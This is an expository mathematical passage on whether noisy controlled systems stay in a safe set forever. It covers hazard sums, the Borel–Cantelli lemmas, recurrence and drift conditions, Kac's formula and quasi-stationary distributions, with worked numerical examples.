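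The same family of systems shows why the theorem needs a closed safe set and continuous dynamics. Removing the origin from the safe set leaves a bounded set that is not closed and has no absorbing subset. Yet a run of the first system from x = 0.5 still has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever, because it approaches zero without reaching it. The same is true if the safe set stays closed but the dynamics are discontinuous, with the state jumping to an unsafe value whenever it is exactly zero. There is again no absorbing subset, and the run from 0.5 has the same chance of staying safe.

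The calculation that gave the 1% bound is a special case of Cordiano and colleagues' result on fading noise. In their model, the next state can be any continuous function of the state, input and disturbance, so the disturbance may multiply the state. Their proof requires the expected squared size of the state to fall towards zero. No policy can achieve this when fresh noise of constant variance is added to the state, because the expected squared size of the next state is then at least that variance. Their result therefore does not conflict with the claim about persistent noise.

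Their other example is additive noise whose variance decays over time. Strictly speaking, it falls outside their model, in which neither the dynamics nor the disturbance distribution changes with time, but one can include it by treating the current noise strength as part of the state.

They also write that, for permanent safety to be likely, the probability of first failing at step t must fall to zero fast enough, but permanent safety depends on the sum of these probabilities over all steps. The sum is at most 1 in any system, so the probabilities always fall to zero. With a constant hazard q, the probability of first failing at step t is q·(1 − q)^(t−1). These probabilities fall exponentially, but they sum to 1, so failure is still certain.

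### How a tiny modelling error changes the answer

A subset is absorbing only if the system stays in it with probability exactly one, so a small change to the system can stop it from being absorbing. For systems with Gaussian noise whose strength varies linearly with the state, Tkachev and Abate show that the safe set can have an absorbing subset only if the noise-free dynamics leave the state where the noise vanishes unchanged. Adding a constant push of 0.01 to the first system above moves the state away from zero, the only state where the noise vanishes. The safe set then has no absorbing subset, and the system eventually leaves it from every starting state.

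Rare disturbances have the same effect on systems with bounded noise. With a cut-off of 2.5, the running example stays safe forever. Suppose that at each step, with a small probability δ, the disturbance is 8 instead. This pushes the state out from anywhere in the safe set, so the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − δ)^n. With δ at one in a billion, the system survives a day at 100 steps per second with probability 99.1%. Over any fixed number of steps, the survival probability approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Over an infinite horizon, it is 1 when δ is zero and 0 for every positive δ. A method that approximates a system's one-step behaviour ever more closely may therefore never approach the right infinite-horizon probability.

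Model error is less likely to overturn the conclusion that the system must eventually leave the safe set. If the chance of exit in one step is at least q from every safe state, an error that changes every one-step probability by less than q leaves some positive chance of exit everywhere, and failure remains certain. Tkachev and Abate find the same asymmetry when they adapt the method of discarding states to an approximate model. Their version keeps a state if the system has almost probability one of moving from it to another remaining state. If the method eventually discards every state, the safe set has no absorbing subset, but if some states always remain, the real system may still have none.

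This limits what engineers can establish from a model learned from data. Suppose an engineer has a month of records at 100 steps per second, about 260 million steps, with no disturbance large enough to cause an exit. If the disturbances are independent, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of such a disturbance at each step is below about 3 divided by the number of steps, or 1.2 in 100 million. That supports a 99% guarantee of staying in the safe set for 2.4 hours, about 1/300 of the record's length. A longer record supports a proportionally longer guarantee, but no finite record can show that the chance is zero.

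A claim of permanent safety therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as a mechanical stop that rules out larger disturbances. Wu and colleagues supply this reason by assuming that the user knows the compact set of possible disturbances. The samples support the guarantee only until the system reaches the invariant set. After that, the guarantee depends entirely on this assumption.

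## Adding up hazards: the Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Failure is certain if the hazard stays above a fixed positive level and impossible if the hazard is zero at every step. If the hazard is always positive but falls toward zero, whether the system can last forever depends on whether its hazards have a finite sum.

### From hazards to survival

The survival probability at step n is the product of the factors 1 − h(t) for every step t up to n. This identity is exact even if the steps are not independent, because each hazard h(t) is conditional on having survived all earlier steps.

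To calculate the hazards, we start with the distribution of the state and move it forward one step. The share that now lies outside the safe set is the hazard. We discard that share, rescale the rest to total probability one, and repeat. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, discuss this procedure for robots that cannot observe their state and plan with a belief, a probability distribution over their possible states. They point out that the usual chance constraint carries only the safe portion of the belief forward. Their constraint carries the whole belief forward and requires enough of its probability to lie on safe states at each step. The resulting probabilities are not hazards, so multiplying them does not in general give the survival probability.

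The infinite-horizon survival probability is positive exactly when every hazard is below 1 and the hazards are summable, meaning that their sum is finite. One half of the proof uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), which gives

survival probability at n ≤ e^(−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n))).

If the hazards sum to infinity, the right-hand side tends to zero. If their sum is finite, the hazards after some step m add up to less than 1/2. A run that reaches step m fails later with at most that probability, so it has at least an even chance of lasting forever. The probability of reaching step m is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

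Two examples, both starting at t = 2, show the difference. If h(t) = 1/t, the factors cancel in a chain:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

The survival probability tends to zero, so failure is certain. But the mean exit time is infinite, because it equals the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. A run that has survived n steps has exactly an even chance of surviving to step 2n, so a system that has lasted a century has an even chance of lasting another.

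If h(t) = 1/t², each factor is (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and the product simplifies to

survival probability at n = (n + 1)/(2n),

which tends to 1/2. Half of all runs last forever, and most of the risk comes early. A run that has survived 100 steps, or one second at 100 steps per second, has a 99% chance of never failing.

For hazards of the form 1/t^α, the sum is finite only if α is greater than 1. Durham University's lecture notes *Sequences of events and their limits* give two cases closer to the boundary. The sum of 1/(t·log t) is infinite, while the sum of 1/(t·(log t)²) is finite. With the first of these hazards, a run that has lasted 1,000 steps has about an even chance of reaching a million and, if it does, about an even chance of reaching a trillion, but it eventually fails. With the second, it has about an 87% chance of lasting forever.

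### The two lemmas

Hazards can be hard to calculate because they depend on how the surviving runs are distributed. The probability that the state is unsafe at step t, whatever happened before, is often easier to find. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas use such unconditional probabilities. They apply to any sequence of events A(1), A(2), and so on, where A(t) might be the event that the state is unsafe at step t.

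The first lemma states that if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of them occur. The events need not be independent. Sigman (2009), in *Borel-Cantelli Lemmas*, proves it by counting the events that occur. The expected count equals the sum of the probabilities, which is finite. If the count were infinite with positive probability, its expected value would be infinite, so the count is finite almost surely.

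The second lemma states that if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then almost surely infinitely many of them occur. For any step m, the chance that none of the events from m to n occurs is the product of the factors 1 − P(A(t)). By the same inequality as before, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of their probabilities, which tends to zero as n grows. So almost surely at least one event occurs at or after every step m, and therefore infinitely many occur.

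The first lemma shows only that the number of unsafe steps is finite, which is not enough for safety because a system that is unsafe even once has failed. By Boole's inequality, the probability that no unsafe step ever occurs is at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe. This bound is informative only if the sum is below 1.

Failure can be certain even when the probabilities of failing at each step add up to only 1. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing at each step until its first failure, after which the operator fits a guard that prevents any more. The probabilities of failing at each step, calculated before the machine starts, add up to 1, as with any constant hazard. The first lemma implies that the machine fails only finitely often, but it is still certain to fail once.

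A sum above 1 does not show that failure is likely, either, because the sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, and a single long excursion can contribute many of them. If a system has a 5% chance of ever leaving its safe set, and whenever it leaves it stays outside for 100 steps before returning for good, the sum is 5 but the survival probability is 95%. Cordiano and colleagues avoid this overcounting by adding up only first violations.

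### When the events depend on each other

The second lemma can fail if the events are not independent. Durham University's notes give an example with a single random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let A(t) be the event that U is below 1/t. Its probability is 1/t, so the sum of the probabilities is infinite. But for any positive U, the events stop once t exceeds 1/U. If U is 0.3, for example, they occur at steps 1, 2 and 3 and never again.

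The hazards give the right answer in this example. Counting from step 2, the hazard is 1/2 at that step and zero afterwards, because a run with U at or above 1/2 avoids every later event. Half of the runs therefore never have an event. If the events were independent with the same probabilities, the hazard at step t would be 1/t and an event would almost surely occur.

The second lemma requires some condition on how the events depend on each other, but a weaker one than full independence is enough, although Harvard University's lecture notes *Borel Cantelli* call independence necessary. Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma*, collect several weaker conditions, including a result by Erdős and Rényi that it is enough for every two of the events to be independent of each other. If S is the expected number of the first n events that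 occur, this condition makes the variance of that number at most S. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that none of them occurs to 1/S, compared with e^(−S) under full independence.

Chung and Erdős report in *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma* (1952) that Borel noticed a condition on hazards that can replace independence. The condition is that the probabilities of each event, given that no earlier event has occurred, sum to infinity. By the product identity, at least one event then occurs almost surely, so indefinite survival has probability zero. To conclude that infinitely many events occur, the same condition must hold when the events before any given step are ignored. The machine with the guard shows why, since its hazard is 1% at every step but it fails only once.

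The French mathematician Paul Lévy found a version that covers both lemmas and allows any kind of dependence. At each step of a run, take the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far in that run, and keep a running total. This total may differ from run to run. Roch (2012), in *Martingales in L2 (continued)*, lecture notes that draw on the textbooks by Durrett and Williams, states the result in two parts:

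- On almost every run where the total stays finite, only finitely many events occur.
- On almost every run where the total grows without limit, infinitely many events occur, and the number of events divided by the total tends to 1.

The proof subtracts the running total from the number of events so far. This difference is a martingale, meaning its expected change at each step, given the past, is zero. Its variance grows no faster than the total. If the total stays finite, the difference settles to a finite value, so the number of events is finite as well. If the total grows without limit, the difference becomes negligible in comparison, so the number of events does too grow without limit. For independent events the past is irrelevant, so the total is the sum of the ordinary probabilities and the second lemma follows. The Lean community's *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma* contains a computer-checked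 proof of Lévy's result.

Lévy's version applies to the controllers discussed earlier. With standard Gaussian noise and safe limits of ±5, the state has at least a 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ chance of being outside the limits at the next step under every controller, whatever has happened before. If the system keeps running after each exit, the sum of these chances grows by at least that much per step, so in the long run the state is outside for at least one step in about 1.7 million.

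For runs of finite length, the probability that no event has occurred by a given step and the total has reached at least s is at most e^(−s). *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) proves this for information that shrinks over time, but the argument also works for information that accumulates. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets at every step that no event will occur. If the event has probability p given the past, fair odds multiply the stake by 1/(1 − p) when the gambler wins and reduce it to zero otherwise, so the expected stake stays at 1. On a run with no event and a total of at least s, the stake is at least e^s. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a stake that large is at most e^(−s).

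Engineers could use this bound to check a risk model. If the model's step-by-step risks add up to 10 over a run that never failed, such a run has a probability of at most 1 in 22,000 under the model, which is strong evidence that the model overstates the risk. Freedman's *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli* extends the idea to runs with any number of events, showing that large gaps between the number of events and the total risk are exponentially unlikely.

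According to *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022), lower bounds on the conditional probabilities are enough to prove that failure is certain if the bounds have an infinite sum, and they need not hold in exceptional circumstances whose probabilities have a finite sum. Proving that survival is possible requires upper bounds that hold far into the future.

### A falling failure rate without safer units

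The hazard is an average over all the runs that have survived so far, so it can fall even if no individual system becomes safer. Suppose half of the units in a fleet are immune to failure, while each of the others fails with probability 1% at every step. Nobody can tell the two types apart. Among the vulnerable units, a fraction 0.99^n survives n steps, so for a unit picked at random

survival probability at n = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^n.

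The observed hazard at any step is 1% times the share of vulnerable units among those still running.

| Step | Vulnerable share of units still running | Observed hazard | Units surviving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 68.3% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 0.0066% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0044% | 0.000044% | 50.002% |

The observed hazard falls towards zero because the vulnerable units drop out. These observed hazards add up to about 0.69, so the summability criterion correctly gives a unit of unknown type a positive chance of permanent survival, which is one half. But if the unit's type is known, its hazards add up to zero if it is immune and to infinity if it is vulnerable.

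Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe many such effects in populations of people, animals and machines. When a population consists of two groups with constant hazards, the observed hazard moves towards that of the more robust group. The observed hazard can also fall while the vulnerable group's hazard rises. In one example, 5% of the population is immune, and the hazard rate of the rest is 0.002x at age x. With these values, the observed rate falls from a peak of about 0.065 near age 44 to about 0.01 by age 75, while the vulnerable group's rate rises from about 0.09 to 0.15.

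Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, describes a similar case with the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled times between failures seemed to show a falling failure rate. When he analysed each airplane separately, the times fitted an exponential distribution, which has a constant failure rate, but the rate differed between airplanes. He could analyse them separately because their systems were repaired and failed again, so this check is not available when the first failure destroys the unit.

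Mixed populations also distort comparisons between designs. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* considers a medical trial in which half of the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Without treatment, the hazard rate is 0.5 for carriers and 0.1 for the others, and treatment halves both. At the start, treatment also halves the observed rate. By time 5, however, the average among surviving patients is about 0.104 with treatment and 0.148 without, a reduction of only 30%, because the treatment has kept more of the high-risk patients alive. An engineer who compared two controllers by their failure rates late in a test could underrate the better one for the same reason.

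A falling failure rate supports predictions about the surviving units. In the fleet above, a unit that has run for 500 steps is much less likely to fail at the next step than a new one, because it is probably immune. The falling rate does not show that running the units made them safer, or that the next batch will be safer. A new unit from the same factory still has a 0.5% chance of failing at its first step.

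We also cannot tell from the record whether the hazard will keep falling. Suppose each unit in the robust half of the fleet had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, instead of being immune. In a fleet of 1,000 units, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500 robust ones failed in the first 1,000 steps, and the record would then look just like that of a fleet with immune units. But the observed hazard would level off at one in a million instead of falling to zero, so the hazards would add up to infinity and every unit would eventually fail.

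## Recurrence: why stable systems still visit unsafe states

To add up hazards, we have to know them far into the future. If a system's law does not change with time, it can be enough to know whether the state keeps returning to some central region. Engineers call a system that does this stable, but this kind of stability guarantees that the system will visit every unsafe region within its reach, because each return gives it another chance to fail.

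In their widely used textbook *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability*, Meyn and Tweedie call a system stable if it stays near reasonable values. A stable aircraft, for example, returns to level flight after a disturbance. They write that with random noise "we cannot expect totally unvarying systems", and they aim only to rule out explosive or wildly fluctuating behaviour. Another of their examples shows that stability in this sense implies little about safety. A gambler plays the same game repeatedly against a casino, and from the casino's point of view the system is stable if the gambler's fortune eventually falls to zero, even though this ruins the gambler.

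### Recurrent and transient systems

Suppose the controller is fixed and responds only to the present state, and the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. The closed-loop system is then a Markov process whose transition probabilities don't change over time. The same is true if the controller also uses the last few states, provided we count them as part of the present state.

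Such a system is irreducible if, from every starting state, it has a positive chance of eventually reaching every region of positive size (length, area or volume). The running example, x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), is irreducible because Gaussian noise can carry the state into any interval in a single step. The earlier system in which the noise multiplies the state is not irreducible, because it never moves if it starts at the origin.

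An irreducible system is recurrent if, for every region of positive size, a run that starts there visits it infinitely many times on average. It is transient if we can cover the state space with a countable list of regions, each with a finite limit on the average number of visits. Every irreducible system is one or the other. Olsson (2017), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes, proves this for systems with an atom, which is a region where the distribution of the next state is the same from every state. An empty queue is an example. Let r be the probability that a run starting in the atom ever returns to it. Each return is a fresh start, so the probability of at least n returns is r^n, and the average number of visits is

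1 + r + r² + r³ + …

This sum is 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1, and infinite if r equals 1. With r = 0.9, for example, a run visits the atom ten times on average. The rest of the state space behaves the same way.

The running example has no atom, but a technique called splitting creates an artificial one. From any state between −2 and 2, the next state follows a bell curve centred between −1 and 1. The part common to all these curves holds 32% of the probability. We can therefore generate the next state by first tossing a coin that lands heads 32% of the time. On heads, we draw the next state from the common part, which does not depend on the present state, so the system makes a fresh start.

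Harris recurrence is slightly stronger than recurrence. A system is Harris recurrent if, wherever it starts, it almost surely visits every region of positive size infinitely often. It is positive recurrent if it also has a stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution over states that stays the same from step to step. *Regenerative bootstrap for β-null recurrent Markov chains* (2024) explains that in a null recurrent system the corresponding measure has an infinite total, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution.

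Changing the coefficient 0.5 in the running example produces all three types of behaviour. The times in the table are for a run that starts at x = 0.

| Coefficient | Type | Mean time to leave ±5 | Long-run share of time outside ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | positive recurrent | about 68,000 steps | 0.0015% |
| 1 | null recurrent | about 31 steps | 100% |
| 1.1 | transient | about 15 steps | 100% |

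With coefficient 1, the state is a random walk. It returns to every interval infinitely often, but the mean wait between visits to a bounded interval is infinite, so the share of time it spends within ±5 shrinks to zero. With coefficient 1.1, the state eventually leaves every bounded interval for good. The ratio x(t)/1.1^t settles to a limit because later disturbances change it less and less. For a run that starts at zero, this limit is Gaussian with standard deviation 2.2. It is almost surely nonzero, so the state grows like 1.1^t.

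### How the pull towards the centre produces failures

We can prove recurrence without solving the system by using a Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. We choose a function V(x) that is never negative, such as the squared distance from the origin, and a central region C. The condition requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average whenever the state is outside C:

expected value of V(x(t+1)), given x(t) = x, ≤ V(x) − ε.

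It also requires the expected next value of V to stay below some finite limit while the state is inside C.

In the running example, we can take V(x) = x² and let C be the interval from −2 to 2. The expected next value of V is 0.25x² + 1, which is at least 2 below x² whenever |x| > 2, so the condition holds with ε = 2.

The condition first limits how long the system can stay away from C on average. V starts at x², loses at least 2 per step on average until the system reaches C, and cannot fall below zero, so the system takes at most x²/2 steps on average to get there. From x = 5, the average is at most 12.5 steps. *Stability of Markovian Processes I* (Meyn and Tweedie, 1992) proves this bound with a discrete form of Dynkin's formula, which adds up the expected changes in V until the system reaches C.

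From inside C, the expected value of V after one step is at most 2. The system therefore returns to C within two steps on average, counting the first, and visits C infinitely often over an endless run.

Whenever the state is in C, the noise pushes it out of the safe set at the next step with probability at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The system keeps returning to C, so an exit almost surely happens eventually. After each exit the system returns to C and the same argument applies, so it almost surely leaves the safe set infinitely often.

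In some systems, only an unlucky series of disturbances can cause a failure. Meyn and Tweedie's general lemma also covers these systems. For any two regions A and B, if the chance of ever reaching B is at least some fixed positive number from every state in A, then almost every run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often.

The uniform lower bound on the hazard already guarantees that the running example leaves ±5. The recurrence argument also works without such a bound. Suppose the only unsafe states are those between 8 and 9, perhaps because a machine resonates at those speeds. The safe set is then unbounded, and from a state such as 1,000 the chance of landing between 8 and 9 at the next step is practically zero. But the system keeps returning to C, where that chance is at least a fixed positive number, so it visits the unsafe band infinitely often. At 100 steps per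 second, the mean time between visits is about 150 years.

A stronger pull makes failures rarer but cannot prevent them. The controller that completely cancels the old state raises the mean time to leave ±5 from about 68,000 steps to 1.7 million.

Harris recurrence also follows from a weaker drift condition, which requires only that V not increase on average while the state is outside C. In addition, V must grow without limit as the state moves away, C must be compact, and the system must satisfy a continuity condition discussed below. Until the state reaches C, V is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present one. A non-negative supermartingale almost surely converges to a finite value, so the state cannot go to infinity without first returning to C. For the random walk, log(1 + |x|) is a suitable V outside a large enough interval. This weaker condition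 does not guarantee a finite mean return time.

### Reaching the unsafe region or escaping to infinity

We can often show that a system will leave a bounded safe set even if we do not know whether it is recurrent. In their textbook, Meyn and Tweedie remark that an exchange rate without stability typically shows "instability of the grossest kind" and heads to infinity. Their 1992 paper proves more precisely that almost every run either enters a part of the state space where the system is Harris recurrent or leaves every compact set for good.

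If the system is irreducible, it can reach every region of positive size, including those outside a bounded safe set. A run that enters the recurrent part therefore visits those unsafe states. A run that leaves every compact set also leaves the safe set, because a bounded set fits inside a compact one. If the safe set is unbounded, a run may be able to leave every compact set and stay safe, so drift away from danger can help.

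Roughly, the theorem requires that part of the probability distribution of the state one or more steps ahead vary continuously with the present state, and that this part have positive probability from every state. Meyn and Tweedie show that a linear system whose noise has a continuous density meets this requirement if the noise, acting over several steps, can push the state in every direction. The vehicle with gusts does so because a gust changes its velocity first and its position one step later.

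Without continuity, a transient system can stay in a bounded set forever. The earlier system with multiplicative noise and a jump from zero to an unsafe value can do this. It is irreducible, since the jump lets it reach every interval even from zero. But a run from 0.5 will probably approach zero forever without reaching it. Such a run visits any interval a positive distance from zero only finitely many times, as expected of a transient system, yet it never leaves the safe set.

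The theorem also applies to only one fixed controller at a time, whereas the uniform bound covers controllers that change their rule over time as well. Adding a clock to the state makes the law constant again, but the theorem is then uninformative, because the clock goes to infinity whatever the physical state does.

### What Harris recurrence adds

Ordinary recurrence allows the system to avoid the unsafe region from a negligible set of starting states. *Harris recurrence of Metropolis-within-Gibbs and trans-dimensional Markov chains* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2006) describes a system with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. From any state x above 1, it jumps to state 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise moves up to x + 1. Once in state 1, it stays there. The stationary distribution puts all its probability on state 1, so the other states are negligible and the system counts as recurrent.

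Suppose state 1 is a failure. For a run from state x, the hazards are the same as in the earlier example with h(t) = 1/t², starting at t = x, so the probability of never failing is (x − 1)/x. A run from state 10 therefore has a 90% chance of staying safe forever, even though the system is recurrent.

In Roberts and Rosenthal's continuous version, the state lies between 0 and 1. From most states, the next state is drawn uniformly from the whole interval. From a state of the form 1/m, for a whole number m, the next state is drawn that way with probability only 1/m², and otherwise it is 1/(m + 1). If states above 0.5 are unsafe, failure is certain from almost every start, but a run from 0.1, or 1/10, has at least a 90% chance of never failing. A start drawn at random would almost surely not have the form 1/m, but people tend to choose round numbers such as 0.1.

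*Rare Event Simulation for Steady-State Probabilities via Recurrency Cycles* (2019) calls systems that have a stationary distribution but are not Harris recurrent "pathological, custom-made examples". But Roberts and Rosenthal find one in a fairly simple simulation algorithm, which updates two coordinates separately and has smooth distributions throughout. If a run starts with the second coordinate at zero, the algorithm may reject every proposal to change it while the first coordinate grows forever.

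The running example has no such exceptions. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an irreducible system with a stationary distribution is Harris recurrent exactly when, from every starting state, it has zero probability of staying in a negligible set forever. The example's Gaussian noise spreads the next state over the whole line, so the state almost surely leaves any set of zero length at the first step.

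### How often the system visits unsafe states

In a positive recurrent system, the stationary distribution gives the frequency of unsafe visits. In the running example, each step multiplies the variance by 0.25 and adds 1. The stationary variance s² satisfies s² = 0.25s² + 1, so s² = 4/3 and the standard deviation is about 1.155. The limits at ±5 are 4.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the probability of being outside them is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is also the long-run share of time the system spends outside them, by a law of large numbers for positive Harris recurrent systems that *A uniformity principle for spatial matching* (2026) restates.

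Kac's formula, named after the mathematician Mark Kac, turns this share into a mean return time:

mean number of steps from one unsafe step to the next = 1 / (long-run share of unsafe steps).

*Exact encounter times for many random walkers on regular and complex networks* (2009) gives an informal derivation. We mark each unsafe step of a long run with a 1 and each safe step with a 0. In 100 million steps of the running example, about 1,490 are unsafe, so the 1s are on average about 67,000 steps apart, or 11 minutes at 100 steps per second.

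This figure need not be close to the mean time to first failure. Kac's formula averages over runs that start in an unsafe state, whereas a real system normally starts in a safe one. Unsafe steps may also come in clusters, and the many short gaps within them lower the average.

A machine with two states, working and broken, shows how much the mean return time can differ from the mean time to first failure. At each step, a working machine breaks with probability 1 in 1,000, and a broken one has a 1% chance of repair. In the long run the machine is broken for 1/11 of the time, so Kac's formula gives a mean return time to the broken state of 11 steps. But a working machine lasts 1,000 steps on average before it first breaks. The mean return time is so short because 99% of returns take a single step, during which the machine stays broken. The other 1% take 1,001 steps on average.

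The effect is small in the running example because the state halves before the new noise arrives. After an unsafe step, the next step is also unsafe with a probability of just under 1%, so the mean time to first failure from x = 0 is about 1% longer than the mean return time. The controller that cancels the old state makes successive states independent, which makes the two means equal.

More generally, *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) describes 1/(long-run share) as the right time scale for both first visits and returns when the unsafe region is small. The distributions of the two times can still differ. *Hitting and return times in ergodic dynamical systems* proves that, as the region shrinks, both can approach the same distribution only if that distribution is exponential. Clusters of visits prevent this because they make a share of the return times very short.

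### Failures that end the run

So far the system has kept running after each exit, which is realistic if it can recover. If the running example describes a room whose temperature briefly passes a comfort limit, we can judge the system by its total time outside the limits. At 100 steps per second, the room spends about 1.3 seconds a day outside them, which few people would call a failure.

If leaving the safe set crashes the system, we can model this by adding a crashed state that the system never leaves. The new model behaves like the old one until the first exit, so if the old one is certain to leave the safe set, the new one is certain to crash. In the long run, however, the old model spends 0.0015% of its time outside the limits, while the new one spends all of its time in the crashed state. The old model's stationary distribution also does not describe the runs that have yet to crash,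 because it includes runs that left the safe set and returned.

The model with a crashed state is also positive Harris recurrent, and so stable in the technical sense, because it is certain to crash from every starting state. Meyn and Tweedie make a similar remark about populations that die out, calling their stability trivial and "rather uninteresting".

The choice between two designs can depend on whether failures end the run. The machine described above breaks once in 1,000 working steps and spends 9% of its time broken. Suppose a second machine breaks ten times as often but always works again at the next step, so it spends 1% of its time broken. If an operator can repair both, the second is better because it works more of the time. If the first breakdown destroys the machine, the first design is better because it lasts 1,000 steps on average, compared with 100 for the second.

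## How fast survival probability decays

For many systems that are certain to fail, survival probability soon begins to fall exponentially, at a rate described by a single number. This happens because the runs that have not yet failed settle into a fixed distribution, whatever state they started from.

### The distribution of the survivors

Suppose we start many runs and discard each one when it leaves the safe set. A quasi-stationary distribution is a distribution of the state that stays the same from one step to the next among the remaining runs. For a stationary distribution, we discard no runs, so those that leave the safe set may return and count again.

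*First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) gives an example in which a coin lands heads with probability 1% and a run ends when two heads come up in a row. A surviving run's future depends only on its last flip, so the run has two possible states, tails or heads. In the quasi-stationary distribution, the last flip was tails in 99.01% of surviving runs and heads in 0.99%. The share of heads is slightly below 1% because runs that got a second head have ended. A run in this distribution ends at the next flip if its last flip was heads and the next one is too, which has a probability of 0.0099 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,100.

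From such a start, the exit time follows an exact law. Let λ be the probability that a run with the quasi-stationary distribution survives one step. The survivors have the same distribution as before, so they survive the next step with probability λ as well, and so on. Therefore

survival probability at step n = λ^n,

and the probability of leaving at exactly step n is λ^(n−1)·(1 − λ). This is a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − λ). The hazard is 1 − λ at every step, so a run that has already lasted a long time is no closer to failure than a new one.

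We can find λ without simulating any runs. The transition operator restricted to the safe set moves a distribution over safe states forward one step and drops the share that has left, without rescaling the rest. It multiplies the quasi-stationary distribution by λ, so λ is one of its eigenvalues. If the system has finitely many states, the operator is a table of transition probabilities with the failed state left out, and a computer can find its eigenvalues directly. For the coin, the table is two by two, and λ is the larger root of λ² − 0.99·λ − 0.0099 = 0, which is 0.999901.

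Under conditions discussed below, λ is the leading eigenvalue, meaning the one with the largest absolute value. Any other starting distribution is a mixture of the quasi-stationary one and components that shrink faster. After those have died out, a run that started from state x has

survival probability at step n ≈ η(x)·λ^n,

where the function η gives the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting at x. The decay rate is −log λ, which is almost equal to 1 − λ when λ is close to 1.

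In the running example without control, λ is about 1 − 1/68,000. The crude geometric bound allowed a mean life 25 times longer because it used the hazard at x = 0, the safest state. The surviving runs are spread around zero, and most exits come from those further out.

### Two systems with exact solutions

When the controller cancels the old state, the system becomes x(t+1) = w(t). Each step draws a new standard Gaussian value, so the runs that stay within ±5 follow a standard Gaussian truncated at ±5 and rescaled to total probability one. This is the quasi-stationary distribution, and the survivors reach it after one step from any start. The survival factor λ equals 1 − q, so the crude bound is exact for this system.

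Brownian motion has no pull towards the centre at all. It is the continuous-time version of a random walk, and its change over a time t is Gaussian with variance σ²·t, independent of the past. Let the safe set be the interval from −a to a. Champagnat and Villemonais (2018), in *General criteria for the study of quasi-stationarity*, prove that a continuous-time system of this kind has a unique quasi-stationary distribution in any bounded connected region, provided that its coefficients are smooth enough and noise acts in every direction. For Brownian motion, their equation for η is

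(σ²/2)·η″(x) = −λ₀·η(x),

where λ₀ is the decay rate and η is zero at both limits. The function η(x) = cos(k·x) solves this equation if λ₀ = σ²k²/2. To be zero at ±a and positive in between, it needs k = π/(2a), which gives

λ₀ = π²σ²/(8a²).

All other solutions change sign inside the interval and decay at least four times as fast. The quasi-stationary density is also proportional to cos(πx/(2a)), so it is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the limits. The survival probability from the centre is about (4/π)·e^(−λ₀t) at late times. The factor 4/π exceeds 1 because survival is most likely when the system starts at the centre.

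For Brownian motion with σ = 1 and limits at ±5, the decay rate is 0.049 per unit of time, and the mean time to exit from the centre is a²/σ² = 25. The random walk with the same limits took about 31 steps. It lasts longer because we check it only at whole steps, so it can cross a limit and return unnoticed between checks. Doubling the limits or halving σ makes the mean exit time of Brownian motion only four times as long.

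### Survivors that can drift away from the limit

Survival probability may not decay exponentially if the safe set is unbounded. Suppose Brownian motion is safe as long as it stays above zero, with no upper limit. If it starts at 5 with σ = 1, the probability that it survives to time t is P(|Z| < 5/√t), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. For large t this is about 4/√t, so the survival probability halves each time t quadruples. The table compares this with the survival probability for a start at the centre of the interval, which is also 5 away from the nearest limit.

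| Time | Survival between −5 and 5 | Survival above a single limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.92% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 13% |
| 10,000 | less than 10⁻²¹⁴ | 4% |

When the only limit is a lower one, the surviving runs are mostly those that have moved far above it, and they keep spreading out. Their distribution never settles into a quasi-stationary one, because the equation above would require the density to be either a sine wave, which becomes negative, or a straight line, whose total is infinite. The hazard falls roughly as 1/(2t). Its integral over time is infinite, so failure is still certain, but the mean exit time is infinite.

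### When the start stops mattering

Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, give two conditions under which the survivors approach a single quasi-stationary distribution exponentially fast, at a rate that holds for every start:

- After some fixed time t₀, the survivors' distributions from all starting states have a common part, which makes up at least a fixed fraction c₁ of each.
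- A run that starts from this common part survives to any later time with at least a fixed fraction c₂ of the probability that the best starting state offers.

The first condition makes runs from different starting points mix. The second rules out a small region from which runs survive far longer than from the common part. If such a region existed, the few runs that started there would eventually make up almost all the survivors, so the distribution of survivors would always depend on where the runs started. When both conditions hold, the probability that the survivors are in any given region differs from its quasi-stationary value by at most (1 − c₁c₂)^⌊t/t₀⌋. The conditions are also necessary for uniform exponential convergence.

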